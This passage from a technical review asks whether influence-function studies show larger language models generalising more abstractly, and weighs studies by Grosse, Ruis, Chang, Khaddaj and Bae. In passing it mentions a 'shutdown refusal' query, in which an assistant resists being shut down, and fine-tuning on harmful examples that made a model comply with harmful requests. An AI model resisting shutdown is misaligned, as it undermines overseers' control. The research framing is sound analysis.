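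These results limit the general claim, but they don't fit the task-dependent view neatly either. Translation is a reusable skill, yet it was just as sensitive to order as a stored fact was. The president query also provides some evidence for the general claim. Grosse and colleagues note that in the larger models, the influential passages still put the office before the name but varied a lot in their exact phrasing. Size may therefore have made the models more tolerant of rewording, though not of reversal, on the kind of task where the task-dependent view predicts little change.

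### Factual and reasoning questions in the same models

Ruis and colleagues compared tasks more directly, using two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They drew the 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, evenly from the whole course of pretraining so that the sample would resemble the full training data.

Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For reasoning, the researchers used only types of problem that a model could solve at least 80 per cent of the time. The smaller model got 20 two-step arithmetic problems, the larger one got 20 linear equations, and both got the same 20 slope problems. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly, and only 16 of these questions were common to both models.

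Their main evidence comes from comparing influence scores between questions. Each question has a list of 5 million scores, one for each document. The correlation between two questions' lists is close to 1 if the same documents help and hinder both answers to the same degree, and close to 0 if a document's influence on one question does not predict its influence on the other.

If a model retrieves stored answers, the correlations in document influence between questions should be low, because a document that gives the height of Everest helps with questions about Everest and few others. If the model has learned a method, the correlations should be high, because a document that explains how to handle brackets helps with every arithmetic problem that contains them. Ruis and colleagues call this kind of knowledge procedural.

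Two documents illustrate the difference. A page of exercises on the order of operations was among the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems. A list of trivia questions ranked first for the question about the world's tallest mountain, which it answers, but it was among the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions. It also answers another of these, about the largest ocean.

Some correlation could arise just because questions of one type look alike. For each type, the researchers therefore found the highest correlation between one of its questions and an unrelated question, then counted how many pairs within the type exceeded it.

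| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest unrelated correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 | 63% |
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| Factual | 7 billion | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| Factual | 35 billion | 0 of 780 | 0% |

The contrast between slopes and facts is very large, but linear equations are an exception. Their average correlation was only 0.16, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of it. They link this to the model solving equations less reliably. The evidence for procedural knowledge therefore covers three of the four combinations of reasoning task and model.

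Layout also affects the correlations. Two of the larger model's slope answers, worded identically except for the numbers, had a correlation of 0.89. Two of the smaller model's slope answers followed the same steps to the same result but had different line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, for the chemical symbol for gold and the name of a housefly's larva. These questions are unrelated, but both had a short answer in quotation marks.

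The control questions stated the answer, as in "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with the real slope problems, compared with 0.32 among the slope problems themselves. The control answers are also much shorter and lack worked steps, so the difference in format could explain the low correlation. But different types of reasoning problem, all with step-by-step answers, also showed little correlation with each other, so a shared step-by-step format doesn't seem to be enough to produce a high correlation.

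Relative to the information in the answer, individual documents usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, even on the questions that the two models shared. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that models rely on a broader set of documents when they reason. But influence was also higher and more variable on the control questions, which required neither recall nor reasoning, than on the reasoning questions. The differences may therefore arise because reasoning answers are long and predictable, rather than because factual answers come from memory.

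### Where the answers appear

If a model retrieves an answer, documents containing that answer should rank highly. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each question, first by hand with keywords and then with a larger language model, and checked the results themselves. They found the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent with the 35-billion-parameter model. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the 7-billion model, each time by combining steps from separate documents, and never with the 35-billion model.

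The researchers searched part of the wider sample to check whether the answers to reasoning questions were missing from the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but were not in the top 500. One such document, a list of sums that included 4 + 5 = 9, ranked 2,140th for a problem that began with 5 + 4. The sum was in the model's training data, but the model apparently didn't depend much on that text.

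For slopes and linear equations, the same search found the answers to only three steps. Few texts calculate the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), so the missing answers are weak evidence of how the models solved these problems. The argument that models used a method even though the answer was available is therefore strongest for arithmetic, which the researchers tested only on the smaller model.

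The fall from 55 to 30 per cent on factual questions may support the general trend, if the larger model depends less on documents that state the answer and more on related ones. But the influence scores may instead be worse at finding the right documents in a larger model. Ruis and colleagues noticed seemingly irrelevant documents in the rankings more often at 35 billion parameters.

They prefer a third explanation, that the larger model's questions were more obscure. One was about when the Beinecke Library opened. The design made this hard to avoid, because a model that knows more facts needs harder questions to get half of them wrong. A rarer fact is less likely to appear in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

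Another count supports this explanation. Across all their searches, the researchers found 73 documents that answered one of the smaller model's factual questions, and 35 of these were in the top 0.02 per cent of the ranking. For the larger model they found only 17, but 15 were in the top 0.02 per cent. If the larger model had moved away from texts that state the answer, or if the scores had missed them, we would expect more of these documents to rank low. The comparison is rough, because the researchers searched the top documents more thoroughly than the rest, which makes rare answers look as if they always rank highly. Still, it gives no reason to treat the fall as abstraction. The 16 shared questions would be a fairer test, but the researchers don't report separate answer-search results for them.

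A more basic problem with using this study to support the second position is that the contrast between facts and reasoning appears in both models, so it is mainly a difference between tasks. Evidence that the effect of size depends on the task would have to show something changing with size on one task and not on the other. There is a hint of this in the table, where reuse of documents across slope problems rose from 63 to 73 per cent while reuse across facts stayed close to zero. But the threshold was different for each type of question and model, and the two models differ in size by a factor of only five.

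### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence the model

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and UC San Diego, covers a wider range of sizes on a single task, recalling facts. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same web text in the same order, then traced 5,415 facts using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

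Their method, TrackStar, is a relative of the influence functions described earlier. It turns the gradient for each text $z$ into a shorter list of numbers $G(z)$, and scores a training text against a query $q$ by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

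Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, an estimate of each parameter's usual gradient size, prevents a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. The random projection $P$ compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, so the researchers can store it once for each training text and reuse it for any query. The matrix $R$ corrects for curvature. The researchers estimate it partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of anything all the queries share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". TrackStar therefore suppresses some token-level influence by design. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists makes the score a cosine similarity, like the one Sindlinger and colleagues use.

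Chang and colleagues measured whether a method finds texts that state the fact, and whether the texts it finds influence the model. For the first, they used mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact, averaged over all queries. A query scores 1 if that text ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. This test doesn't depend on the approximations behind the influence score, but it only measures the effect of one extra step at the end of training.

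The main comparison used the 8-billion-parameter model and a search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. BM25, which ranks texts by shared words, and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning, use no information about the model.

| Source of the sentences | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact found in top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | 0.41 |
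| Gecko | 0.620 | 79% | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | 0.52 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences that TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. They also raised it more than sentences known to state the fact did. A search of all 365 million training passages gave a similar result. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687, and the passages it found raised the probability by 0.83 points. TrackStar had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.338, and its passages raised the probability by 2.11 points.

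So models often learn a fact from texts that don't state it. For a query about where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor who shared only his first name. The passage may have helped the model guess that the name is Ethiopian, and so guess Addis Ababa. For a query about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw.

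These examples make it hard to treat factual recall as retrieving a stored string. The poet's native language can be inferred from his birthplace, and Gerlaw City supports the pattern that places are named after people. Both could count as theme-level influence, although the Gerlaw City example also shares the words "is named after" with the query.

### Two readings of the change with size

TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with model size and with the amount of text each model had trained on, meaning that the most influential sentences more often stated the fact. The researchers conclude that more capable models rely more on such sentences, though even in the 8-billion-parameter model the overlap between influential sentences and those stating the fact was far from complete.

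The rise is unlikely to come just from larger models completing more prompts correctly. The 154-million-parameter model completed 16 per cent of the full set correctly and the 8-billion-parameter model 32 per cent, but the researchers traced the correct answer whether or not the model gave it. For the largest model, the mean reciprocal rank was slightly higher for facts it got wrong (0.379) than for facts it got right (0.358).

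This result can be read as support for the general trend. A text that only shares a first name with the query, or repeats the answer many times, influences the model through particular words. A text that states the fact also gives the correct relation between the subject and the answer. If larger models depend more on texts that state the fact, they are responding less to isolated words and more to what a text means.

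The opposite reading is just as plausible. Influence could move closer to fact-stating texts because larger models respond more strongly to a full match of words. A sentence that states a fact nearly always contains both names, so it shares more words with the query and its answer than a sentence with only one of them, which is why BM25 finds these sentences so easily. The labels reinforce this overlap, because the researchers often identified the right sentence within a Wikipedia summary by checking that it contained both names. They acknowledge that this biases the labels slightly towards shared wording.

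The measure also gives lower scores to some kinds of abstraction. If a larger model drew more on the poet's birthplace and less on direct statements of his language, its mean reciprocal rank would fall. The result shows that influence becomes more factually relevant as models improve, but not that it depends less on wording. To test that, we would need to know whether larger models give more weight to sentences that state the fact in different words from the query, relative to those that use the query's words.

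How often a fact appears in training also matters. In the search of the full training data, when the two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 per cent of the top passages stated the fact. For rarer facts, partial matches were more common. This effect of rarity within a single model strengthens the view that obscure questions caused the fall from 55 to 30 per cent in the Command R models.

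For the most common facts, the share of passages that state the fact dropped again. Chang and colleagues suggest that models learn these facts early, so further passages stating them produce almost no gradient. The same could be true of simple sums. A document containing 5 + 4 = 9 might rank low for an arithmetic problem because the model has already memorised the sum, rather than because it calculates the answer by a general method.

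In their arithmetic tests, the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 9.7 per cent of simple sums and 1.6 per cent of word problems. Yet the top-ranked passages for the correct answers to the sums generally contained arithmetic, and those for the word problems generally contained mathematical operations and similar problems. Passages that look relevant to a method can therefore rank highly even when the model has not mastered it. Ruis and colleagues reduce this problem by using only tasks that their models could do, but a list of relevant documents is still weak evidence that a model has learned the procedure in them.

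### How defenders of a general trend can reply

The best reply draws on the 2023 translation experiment, where influence across languages grew with model size even for a plain factual statement. English rankings may hide this change, because the most useful English text for a fact will usually mention that fact at any model size. The variable phrasing in the president query also fits this reply. These results count against the second position if it means that size does nothing to factual generalisation, but not if it means only that the change is smaller or harder to see.

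Another reply is that influence becomes more conceptual on every task, but at a different model size for each. Dai and colleagues found that influence on grammar went beyond shared words at only 67 million parameters, while role-play queries still produced token-level matches at 810 million. For simple facts, the change may happen at another size, perhaps below that of the smallest model in the 2023 study. However, the tests differ too much in design to compare these sizes directly.

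Sindlinger and colleagues expect fixed grammatical forms to change less, which is closer to the second position. On that view, the amount of change depends on how much of the answer is fixed in advance, and a task like quoting Tolstoy never shifts.

Defenders of the general trend can also question the comparison between facts and reasoning in the Command R models. Low correlations between factual questions don't show that a model learns facts literally, because a question about Everest and a question about Belgium have no useful document in common. Their correlation would be close to zero however abstractly the model had learned each fact. The slope problems, by contrast, are the same problem with different numbers. An equivalent test for facts would use one question asked in many ways, or in several languages, and measure the correlations at each model size.

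## The case that no general trend has been shown

Both views described so far accept that influence becomes more thematic with model size on at least some tasks, and differ over how many. A sceptic can argue that the trend may be real but nobody has shown it, because researchers chose which examples to publish, the examples come from very few models, and in other experiments, small and large models responded to training data in much the same way.

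No author seems to have defended this argument as a whole, and most of the people whose work supports it had other aims. Grosse and colleagues believe in the trend, but they describe how they selected passages in enough detail for a reader to check. Ruis and colleagues also accept the trend, though one of their comparisons between model sizes raises doubts about what influence scores mean. *Small-to-Large Generalization* provides the evidence that small and large models respond alike, but it is about using small models to predict the behaviour of large ones and does not address abstraction.

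### Which passages the 2023 study printed

Grosse and colleagues print passages for both their smallest and their largest model on eight queries: the shutdown refusal, the trade between modules, the paperclip plan, the assistant's goals, the parody, the clips problem, the binary search and the inflation statement. Seven show the shift, but the inflation query mostly doesn't. The translation test adds a ninth query, about what water is made of. Their study of layers used 50 queries, so they had many more to draw on.

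If the seven printed queries were a random sample, they would be strong evidence about these two models. If size made no difference and each query was equally likely to look more thematic on either model, all seven would favour the larger model only once in 128 times. But this calculation means little if the researchers picked the clearest cases out of 50 or more. They say they selected a diverse range of queries, but not how they chose which ones to print. They also describe the result differently in different places, writing "consistently" in the list of main findings but only "typically" in the introduction.

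The researchers also filtered the passages. They noticed that a passage often looked irrelevant when nearly all of its influence came from a few tokens, so they measured this concentration and marked the extreme cases as spurious. If $a_i$ is the influence of token $i$ in a passage, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

It equals 1 when a single token has all the influence, and $1/\sqrt{k}$ when $k$ tokens share it equally, which gives 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The cut-off was 2/3, so the filter removed passages in which one or two tokens have almost all the influence. The text that only repeats "paper" passed, presumably because many copies of the word shared the influence.

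The passages that failed the filter may be errors of the method or purely token-level influence, and Grosse and colleagues say they don't know which. The filter exaggerated the shift if it removed more passages from the large model's lists than from the small model's, and understated it if it removed fewer. Ruis and colleagues saw irrelevant documents more often in their larger model, so the filter could plausibly have exaggerated the shift. The main text of the 2023 paper doesn't give the number of passages removed for either model size.

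For three queries, the passage printed for the large model was not the highest-ranked one that passed the filter. In the binary search example, the top three programs scored 0.018, 0.016 and 0.015, so a slightly different estimate could have changed their order. But printing the third program affects how convincing the example looks, because the top-ranked one is Python code that compiles users' test results, and a reader who saw only that program would not guess that the query was about searching a sorted list.

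Skipping passages for the small model's maths query, by contrast, did not exaggerate the shift. The highest-scoring passage the researchers skipped only repeats a few tokens, so printing it would have made the small model look even more literal. It scored 1.089, against 0.411 for the lift-cable passage they printed instead.

An appendix prints the top ten passages for the shutdown query at both sizes, which allows a fairer comparison. Nine of the small model's ten contain the word "existing", in texts on subjects such as Anglican churches, NATO and arsenic in groundwater. The tenth is a page of blog comments that shares phrases such as "as long as" with the query. About seven of the large model's ten concern artificial or alien minds, survival or the refusal of consent. They include scripted replies for a chatbot, a story about a home assistant that won't let its owner out, and an argument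 that the state can't force anyone to donate bone marrow. The other three are a conversation between geometric shapes, a critique of an intelligence report on terrorism and a dispute over the sale of a truck.

The two lists clearly differ, and the choice of a single striking example can't explain the difference. But the large model's list is less abstract than the passages in the main text suggest. At least four of its ten passages share a phrase with the query, and one of these phrases, "continue existing", also appears in several of the small model's passages. The terrorism text's only obvious connection to the query is that it refers to "dependence on the continuation of" conflicts, while the assistant says that its existence "depends on the continuation of" an experiment. The labels are also loose, since one of the small model's passages is a dialogue about the purpose of a soul's existence,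 which a reader looking for themes could easily count as thematic.

Blind ratings would reduce this problem, and the 2023 study came close to having them. The researchers hired crowdworkers through Surge AI and showed them seven frequently used queries, with the top few passages from each model size. The workers knew nothing about the experiment or where the passages came from. However, they were asked to summarise each passage and explain how it related to the query, rather than to rate how abstract the relation was, and people who have to explain a relation will often find one.

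Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found a majority of the passages relevant, but they give this result for all model sizes combined. The relevant passages could have come mostly from the larger models or about equally from all of them. The workers' summaries, which mark the passages that failed the filter, are therefore useful raw material but do not test whether abstraction rises with size.

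Even a complete list of the ten most influential passages covers very little of the influence on a completion. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of scanned passages (tens of thousands of texts) accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers call this a crude measure and suspect it understates the concentration. Taken at face value, it means roughly half the positive influence or more came from texts ranked far below any they describe. The top passages could therefore become more thematic as models grow while the rest stayed much the same.

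### Few models, from few developers

Seven queries on one pair of models give only one comparison between model sizes. Any other difference between the two models, such as chance variation in training, would affect all seven queries. Running more queries on the same pair would teach us more about those two models but not about others.

The main comparisons of influential texts across model sizes cover nine language models: four from Anthropic, two from Cohere, and three that Chang and colleagues trained to study factual recall. The studies also used different queries. Ruis and colleagues used queries about maths and facts, and Chang and colleagues used mainly factual ones, so neither repeated the role-play and parody queries that produced the most striking examples in 2023. Nobody seems to have tested those queries on another developer's models.

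The queries are narrow. Four of the eight are questions to an assistant about AI or about the assistant's own design or fate. Grosse and colleagues describe the change in maths and programming as general, but the passages they print come from one word problem and one search algorithm.

The translation test is the best answer to the objection that two sizes can't show a trend, because it covers all four model sizes. The researchers took each model's top ten passages by rank, so they could not hand-pick them. If size made no difference and every ordering of the four models were equally likely, a steady rise from smallest to largest would occur by chance one time in 24. That is fairly good evidence from one query. The second query adds less than it seems to, because the same four models produced both results, and a model that has learned Korean well will do better on any Korean query. A sceptic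 can accept that size increased transfer between languages in these models and still doubt that the same holds for parody or code, or for another developer's models.

Other researchers can't easily extend the original experiments. Anthropic has not released the four models or their training text, and Ruis and colleagues also used proprietary models and data. They did publish their questions, the models' answers and the full table of correlations between questions, and a later version of the 35-billion-parameter model is public. Others can therefore reanalyse their results, but can't score new questions against the same documents.

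### Changing the whole training set

*Small-to-Large Generalization*, by Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Mądry at MIT, trains models on different data in its main experiment instead of using influence scores. The researchers assembled ten training sets, six from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from methods that select text likely to help with a chosen task. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each set and measured the models' losses on six test sets. For each test set, they checked whether the training data that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

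The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated highly with those of a 760-million-parameter model across the ten training sets, although the small model used 175 times less compute. The compute gap is much wider than the 13-fold gap in size because the larger models also trained on proportionally more text. The correlation was sometimes high even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing.

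Agreement was weaker on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The 40-million-parameter model, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, agreed closely with it only on the other four test sets. The two models agreed on the great majority of individual items in HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, but less well on individual SQuAD items.

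Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose training data for the largest one. They used models of 125 million parameters or more to estimate which texts would help on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Texts chosen with any of these models gave better results than random texts, and the benefit began to shrink only when the smaller model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Texts that help a small model therefore tend to help a larger one too.

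For image classifiers, the researchers computed attribution scores for individual training examples on models of different sizes, then tested how well each set of scores predicted the largest model's losses after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 using the largest model's own scores and about 0.19 using scores from models 1,000 times smaller. Both correlations are low, which the researchers attribute partly to randomness in training and partly to the limits of current methods. For the test images they display, the most helpful and most harmful training pictures also overlapped considerably across model sizes.

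These results are evidence against the idea that large models learn from their data in a wholly different way from small ones. They are much weaker evidence against the shift that Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023, because the largest MIT language model has 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest model in that study. If influence becomes thematic somewhere between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, all of the MIT language models are too small to show it.

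Loss also doesn't show what a model learned from a text. Adding encyclopaedia articles to the training data might teach a small model which names often occur together, and teach a large model facts that it can recognise when they are reworded. Both models would do better on trivia questions and their losses would fall together, so the experiment would record agreement between them even though the large model had generalised more conceptually.

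For the same reason, the weaker agreement on SQuAD and TriviaQA is not evidence of greater abstraction. It shows that the effect of training data changes more with size on some tasks than on others, which broadly fits the task-dependent view. But TriviaQA tests stored facts, and if that view is right, size should matter least there.

### Scoring the same documents on two models

Ruis and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. For each of the 36 questions given to both of their models, they correlated the two models' influence scores across all the documents. The correlations averaged 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in exactly the same words. All the others were below 0.11.

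They connect this low correlation to the 2023 finding about abstraction and conclude that the larger model relies on very different training data. But the correlation would be just as low if the smaller model drew on the more abstract texts, or if neither did. The two models could also depend on different documents of the same kind, such as two web pages that explain how to calculate a slope.

Other results in the same study suggest that similar kinds of documents influenced both models. Among the most influential documents for reasoning questions, text from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange was about 50 times as common as in the training data overall for the smaller model, and 62 times as common for the larger. For factual questions, Wikipedia was 5 times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data for the smaller model, and 6 times as common for the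 larger.

Of the 8 documents in the larger model's top 100 that explain how to calculate a slope, at least 6 were also in the smaller model's top 100. The smaller model's list had 18 such documents, which makes 26 across the two lists, but the researchers found at most 20 different ones, 7 in code and 13 in equations.

Before reading the top documents, the researchers divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to reduce noise. They describe this step only for that part of the analysis, so the overlap may be smaller in the scores used for the correlation. Even so, the overlap is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two models rely on very different data. The correlation covers all 5 million documents, nearly all of which have nothing to do with slopes, so it can be close to zero even when the two models rely on many of the same relevant documents.

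The control questions make the figure of 0.02 more surprising. They needed neither recall nor reasoning, yet in the 35-billion-parameter model their document scores correlated with those for other types of question at 0.05 to 0.10 on average. Scores were therefore more strongly correlated across loosely related questions in one model than across two models given the same question. Part of each score seems to depend on the model, whatever the question. This part could reflect a real difference, if some documents affect one model's parameters more than another's. It could also come from errors in the estimated gradients or curvature, which would carry over to every question because the researchers estimate the curvature once per model.

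### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies differ in most respects that could affect the answer.

| | Khaddaj and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 40–760 million | 7 and 35 billion |
| What varies | Ten whole training sets | 5 million single documents |
| What they measure | Loss after actual training | Estimated influence on one answer |
| Agreement across sizes | High on four of six test sets | Average correlation of 0.02 |

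Even if the models had been the same size in both studies, the results could both be right. Suppose that a document's influence score is the sum of two parts. One depends on its source, such as Wikipedia, and is the same for both models. The other is peculiar to that document and that model, and has 49 times the variance of the first. For single documents, the correlation between the two models' scores is then $1/(1+49)$, or 0.02. If we instead average the scores of $n$ documents from each source, the peculiar parts largely cancel out, and the correlation rises to

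$$\frac{1}{1+49/n}.$$

The correlation is 0.67 for 100 documents and 0.95 for 1,000. The variance of 49 is an illustration, chosen to match the observed correlation of 0.02, and real errors may cancel less completely. But the example shows that two models' influence scores can be almost uncorrelated for single documents even if the models respond nearly identically to large collections.

The high correlations at MIT therefore don't show that the influence scores from Cohere's models are wrong, and the low correlation between those scores doesn't show that small models are poor guides to large ones. Neither result settles whether larger models generalise more abstractly, because that depends on which documents within a collection matter and why, and an average over the collection doesn't show this.

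The image-classifier experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because the MIT researchers scored individual examples and found the scores similar across model sizes. If the same were true of language models, much of the disagreement between Cohere's two models would have to come from noise. But classifying photographs is very different from answering questions, and the researchers used a different attribution method, so their result is only weak evidence about language models.

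### What a second model of the same size would add

A correlation of 0.02 is hard to interpret without knowing what correlation to expect between two models of the same size. To estimate that, researchers could train a second 7-billion-parameter model on the same documents with the same recipe but a different random seed, which would change its starting parameters and the order of its training data. They could then score the same 36 questions on both models.

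If the correlation between these two models were also about 0.02, we could learn nothing about size from the figure for 7 and 35 billion parameters, since any two models would disagree as much. If it were, say, 0.6, most of the disagreement between the two sizes would come from size or something that changes with it. Even then, the result would show only that larger models depend on different documents. Someone would still have to check whether those documents were more abstract.

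Some differences in the 2023 examples could also be due to the random seed, because the comparison used only one model at each size. It seems unlikely that a new seed would replace nine passages containing "existing" with science fiction about computers. But a smaller difference, such as the rise from 38 to 51 appearances of slope explanations between Cohere's two models, could fall within the normal variation between training runs. No published measurement of that variation seems to exist for models of this size.

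## Are influence scores equally trustworthy at every model size?

Comparing influential passages across model sizes requires influence scores that are about equally accurate at each size. If the scores were less accurate for small models, they might rank thematic passages too low even when a small model depended on them. Larger models would then appear to generalise more abstractly only because their scores were more accurate. A bias that changed with size could also produce this apparent trend by itself.

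### What the scores approximate in a partly trained network

The original influence formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Bae and colleagues showed that the formula researchers use in practice, with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and damping $\lambda$, describes the modified retraining procedure mentioned earlier, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters $\theta^s$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

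$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;+\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term replaces the training loss with a Bregman divergence $D_i$, which here measures how far the new predictions on training example $i$ have moved from those of the trained model. The second term rewards better prediction of the passage $z$, with a small weight $\epsilon$. The third term penalises any movement of the parameters.

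When $\epsilon$ is zero, the trained parameters already minimise this expression, however early training stopped. As $\epsilon$ increases from zero, the parameters start to move at the rate $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which is the damped influence formula. The damped formula is therefore exact for this procedure rather than an approximation to the original one, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also points out.

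An influence score therefore estimates what would happen if the finished model learned slightly more from a passage while its other predictions stayed nearly fixed. This can differ greatly from the effect of training without the passage. Suppose a set of worked sums changed how a model handled arithmetic early in training, and much of its later learning built on that change. Retraining without the sums might produce a very different model, but the score depends only on the finished model, which may have almost nothing left to learn from them. If large and small models learn different things early on, the difference might not show up in the scores.

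### Tests against retraining and known sources

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared influence scores with the effects of removing examples and retraining, and concluded that the scores were often wrong. According to Bae and colleagues, the study found that accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method of approximating the curvature, and the query. If width and depth affect accuracy, model size might too.

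Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement with retraining to five sources. Three are differences between the procedures:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while influence functions start from the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
- Extra training changes an unfinished model, whether or not an example is missing.

The other two are errors in the calculation, which treats a curved response as a straight line and solves the resulting equations only approximately. The three differences in procedure accounted for most of the disagreement in the neural networks tested. One of these networks was a two-layer language model, for which unfinished training mattered most.

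For five image classifiers, the correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while the correlation with the proximal Bregman response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. These figures are rough because the researchers removed only 20 examples, one at a time, from each network's training data, but the contrast is large. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, also says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. The 2023 study's successful check on the 810-million-parameter model used the proximal Bregman response, so it doesn't show that the scores would predict the results of full retraining.

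Bae and colleagues also varied the size of a small network that classified handwritten digits. The straight-line error fell as the network widened, but they found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five sources of error. If width has the same effect in language models, scores might become slightly more accurate as models grow. But this error was already small, and a digit classifier is a poor guide to a model with 52 billion parameters.

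Later tests on language models mostly use fine-tuning, where researchers know more about which data caused a behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In one experiment, fine-tuning on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and some harmless ones raised Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0.24 per cent to about 90 per cent. Harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48 per cent, so the harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the change.

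The researchers then checked whether the top-ranked example for each harmful reply was itself harmful. When half the data were harmful, three influence methods succeeded 92.5 to 95 per cent of the time on Llama. When only 20 of 250 examples were harmful, they succeeded 0.1 to 7.3 per cent of the time, below the 8 per cent expected by chance. A method that compares the model's internal representations of texts succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time.

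This test favours methods based on similarity, because an example counts as correct if it belongs to the same category as the query, even if another example had more effect on the reply. The experiments didn't test EK-FAC. They covered fine-tuning at about one model size, so they don't show whether accuracy changes with size.

The accuracy of influence scores can vary greatly between tasks. When Li and colleagues used influence methods to look for training examples of the same type as the query, the methods succeeded 94 to 99 per cent of the time on arithmetic problems but only 27 to 44 per cent of the time on sentences labelled by emotion. If the effect of model size seems to depend on the task, some of the differences between tasks could therefore come from the accuracy of the scores rather than from how models learn.

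### How damping can change the ranking

Damping can reverse the order of two passages even when the calculation has no error. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the query's loss is (1, 1). A passage that shares the query's words has gradient (3, 0), and a passage that shares the query's theme has gradient (0, 1). The curvature is 9 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. To score a passage, we multiply its gradient by the query's in each direction, divide by the curvature plus the damping, and add the two results.

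| Damping | Word-sharing text | Theme-sharing text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 9 = 0.33 | 1 / 0.5 = 2.0 |
| 10 | 3 / 19 = 0.16 | 1 / 10.5 = 0.10 |

Without damping, the thematic text scores six times as high as the word-sharing text. With the same model and texts but a damping of 10, the word-sharing text scores higher. The order changes at a damping of 3.75.

The example assumes that shared wording acts in a sharply curved direction and shared meaning in a flat one. If the reverse were true, damping would favour shared meaning. *Steering by Influence* offers some support for the assumption, since it describes the curvature correction as favouring concept-specific influence over directions that disturb the model broadly. Strong damping weakens that correction, and at the extreme the score becomes a plain comparison of gradients.

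A fixed damping value would therefore be a poor choice for comparing model sizes, since it could make one model look more literal than another only because its loss is flatter. In the example, with a damping of 1, the thematic text scores 0.67 and the word-sharing text scores 0.30. With the same damping in a second model whose curvatures are all ten times smaller, the word-sharing text scores higher, at 1.58 to 0.95.

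Grosse and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the damping to one tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the example, this gives a damping of 0.475 and scores of 0.32 for the word-sharing text and 1.03 for the thematic one. If every curvature changes by the same factor, the damping changes by that factor too, and the texts stay in the same order. Sindlinger and colleagues also used a multiplier of one tenth for every training budget, but damped each of the two small matrices in K-FAC separately. Bae and colleagues used a fixed value of 0.001 in most of their experiments, but they were not comparing the influential texts of different language models.

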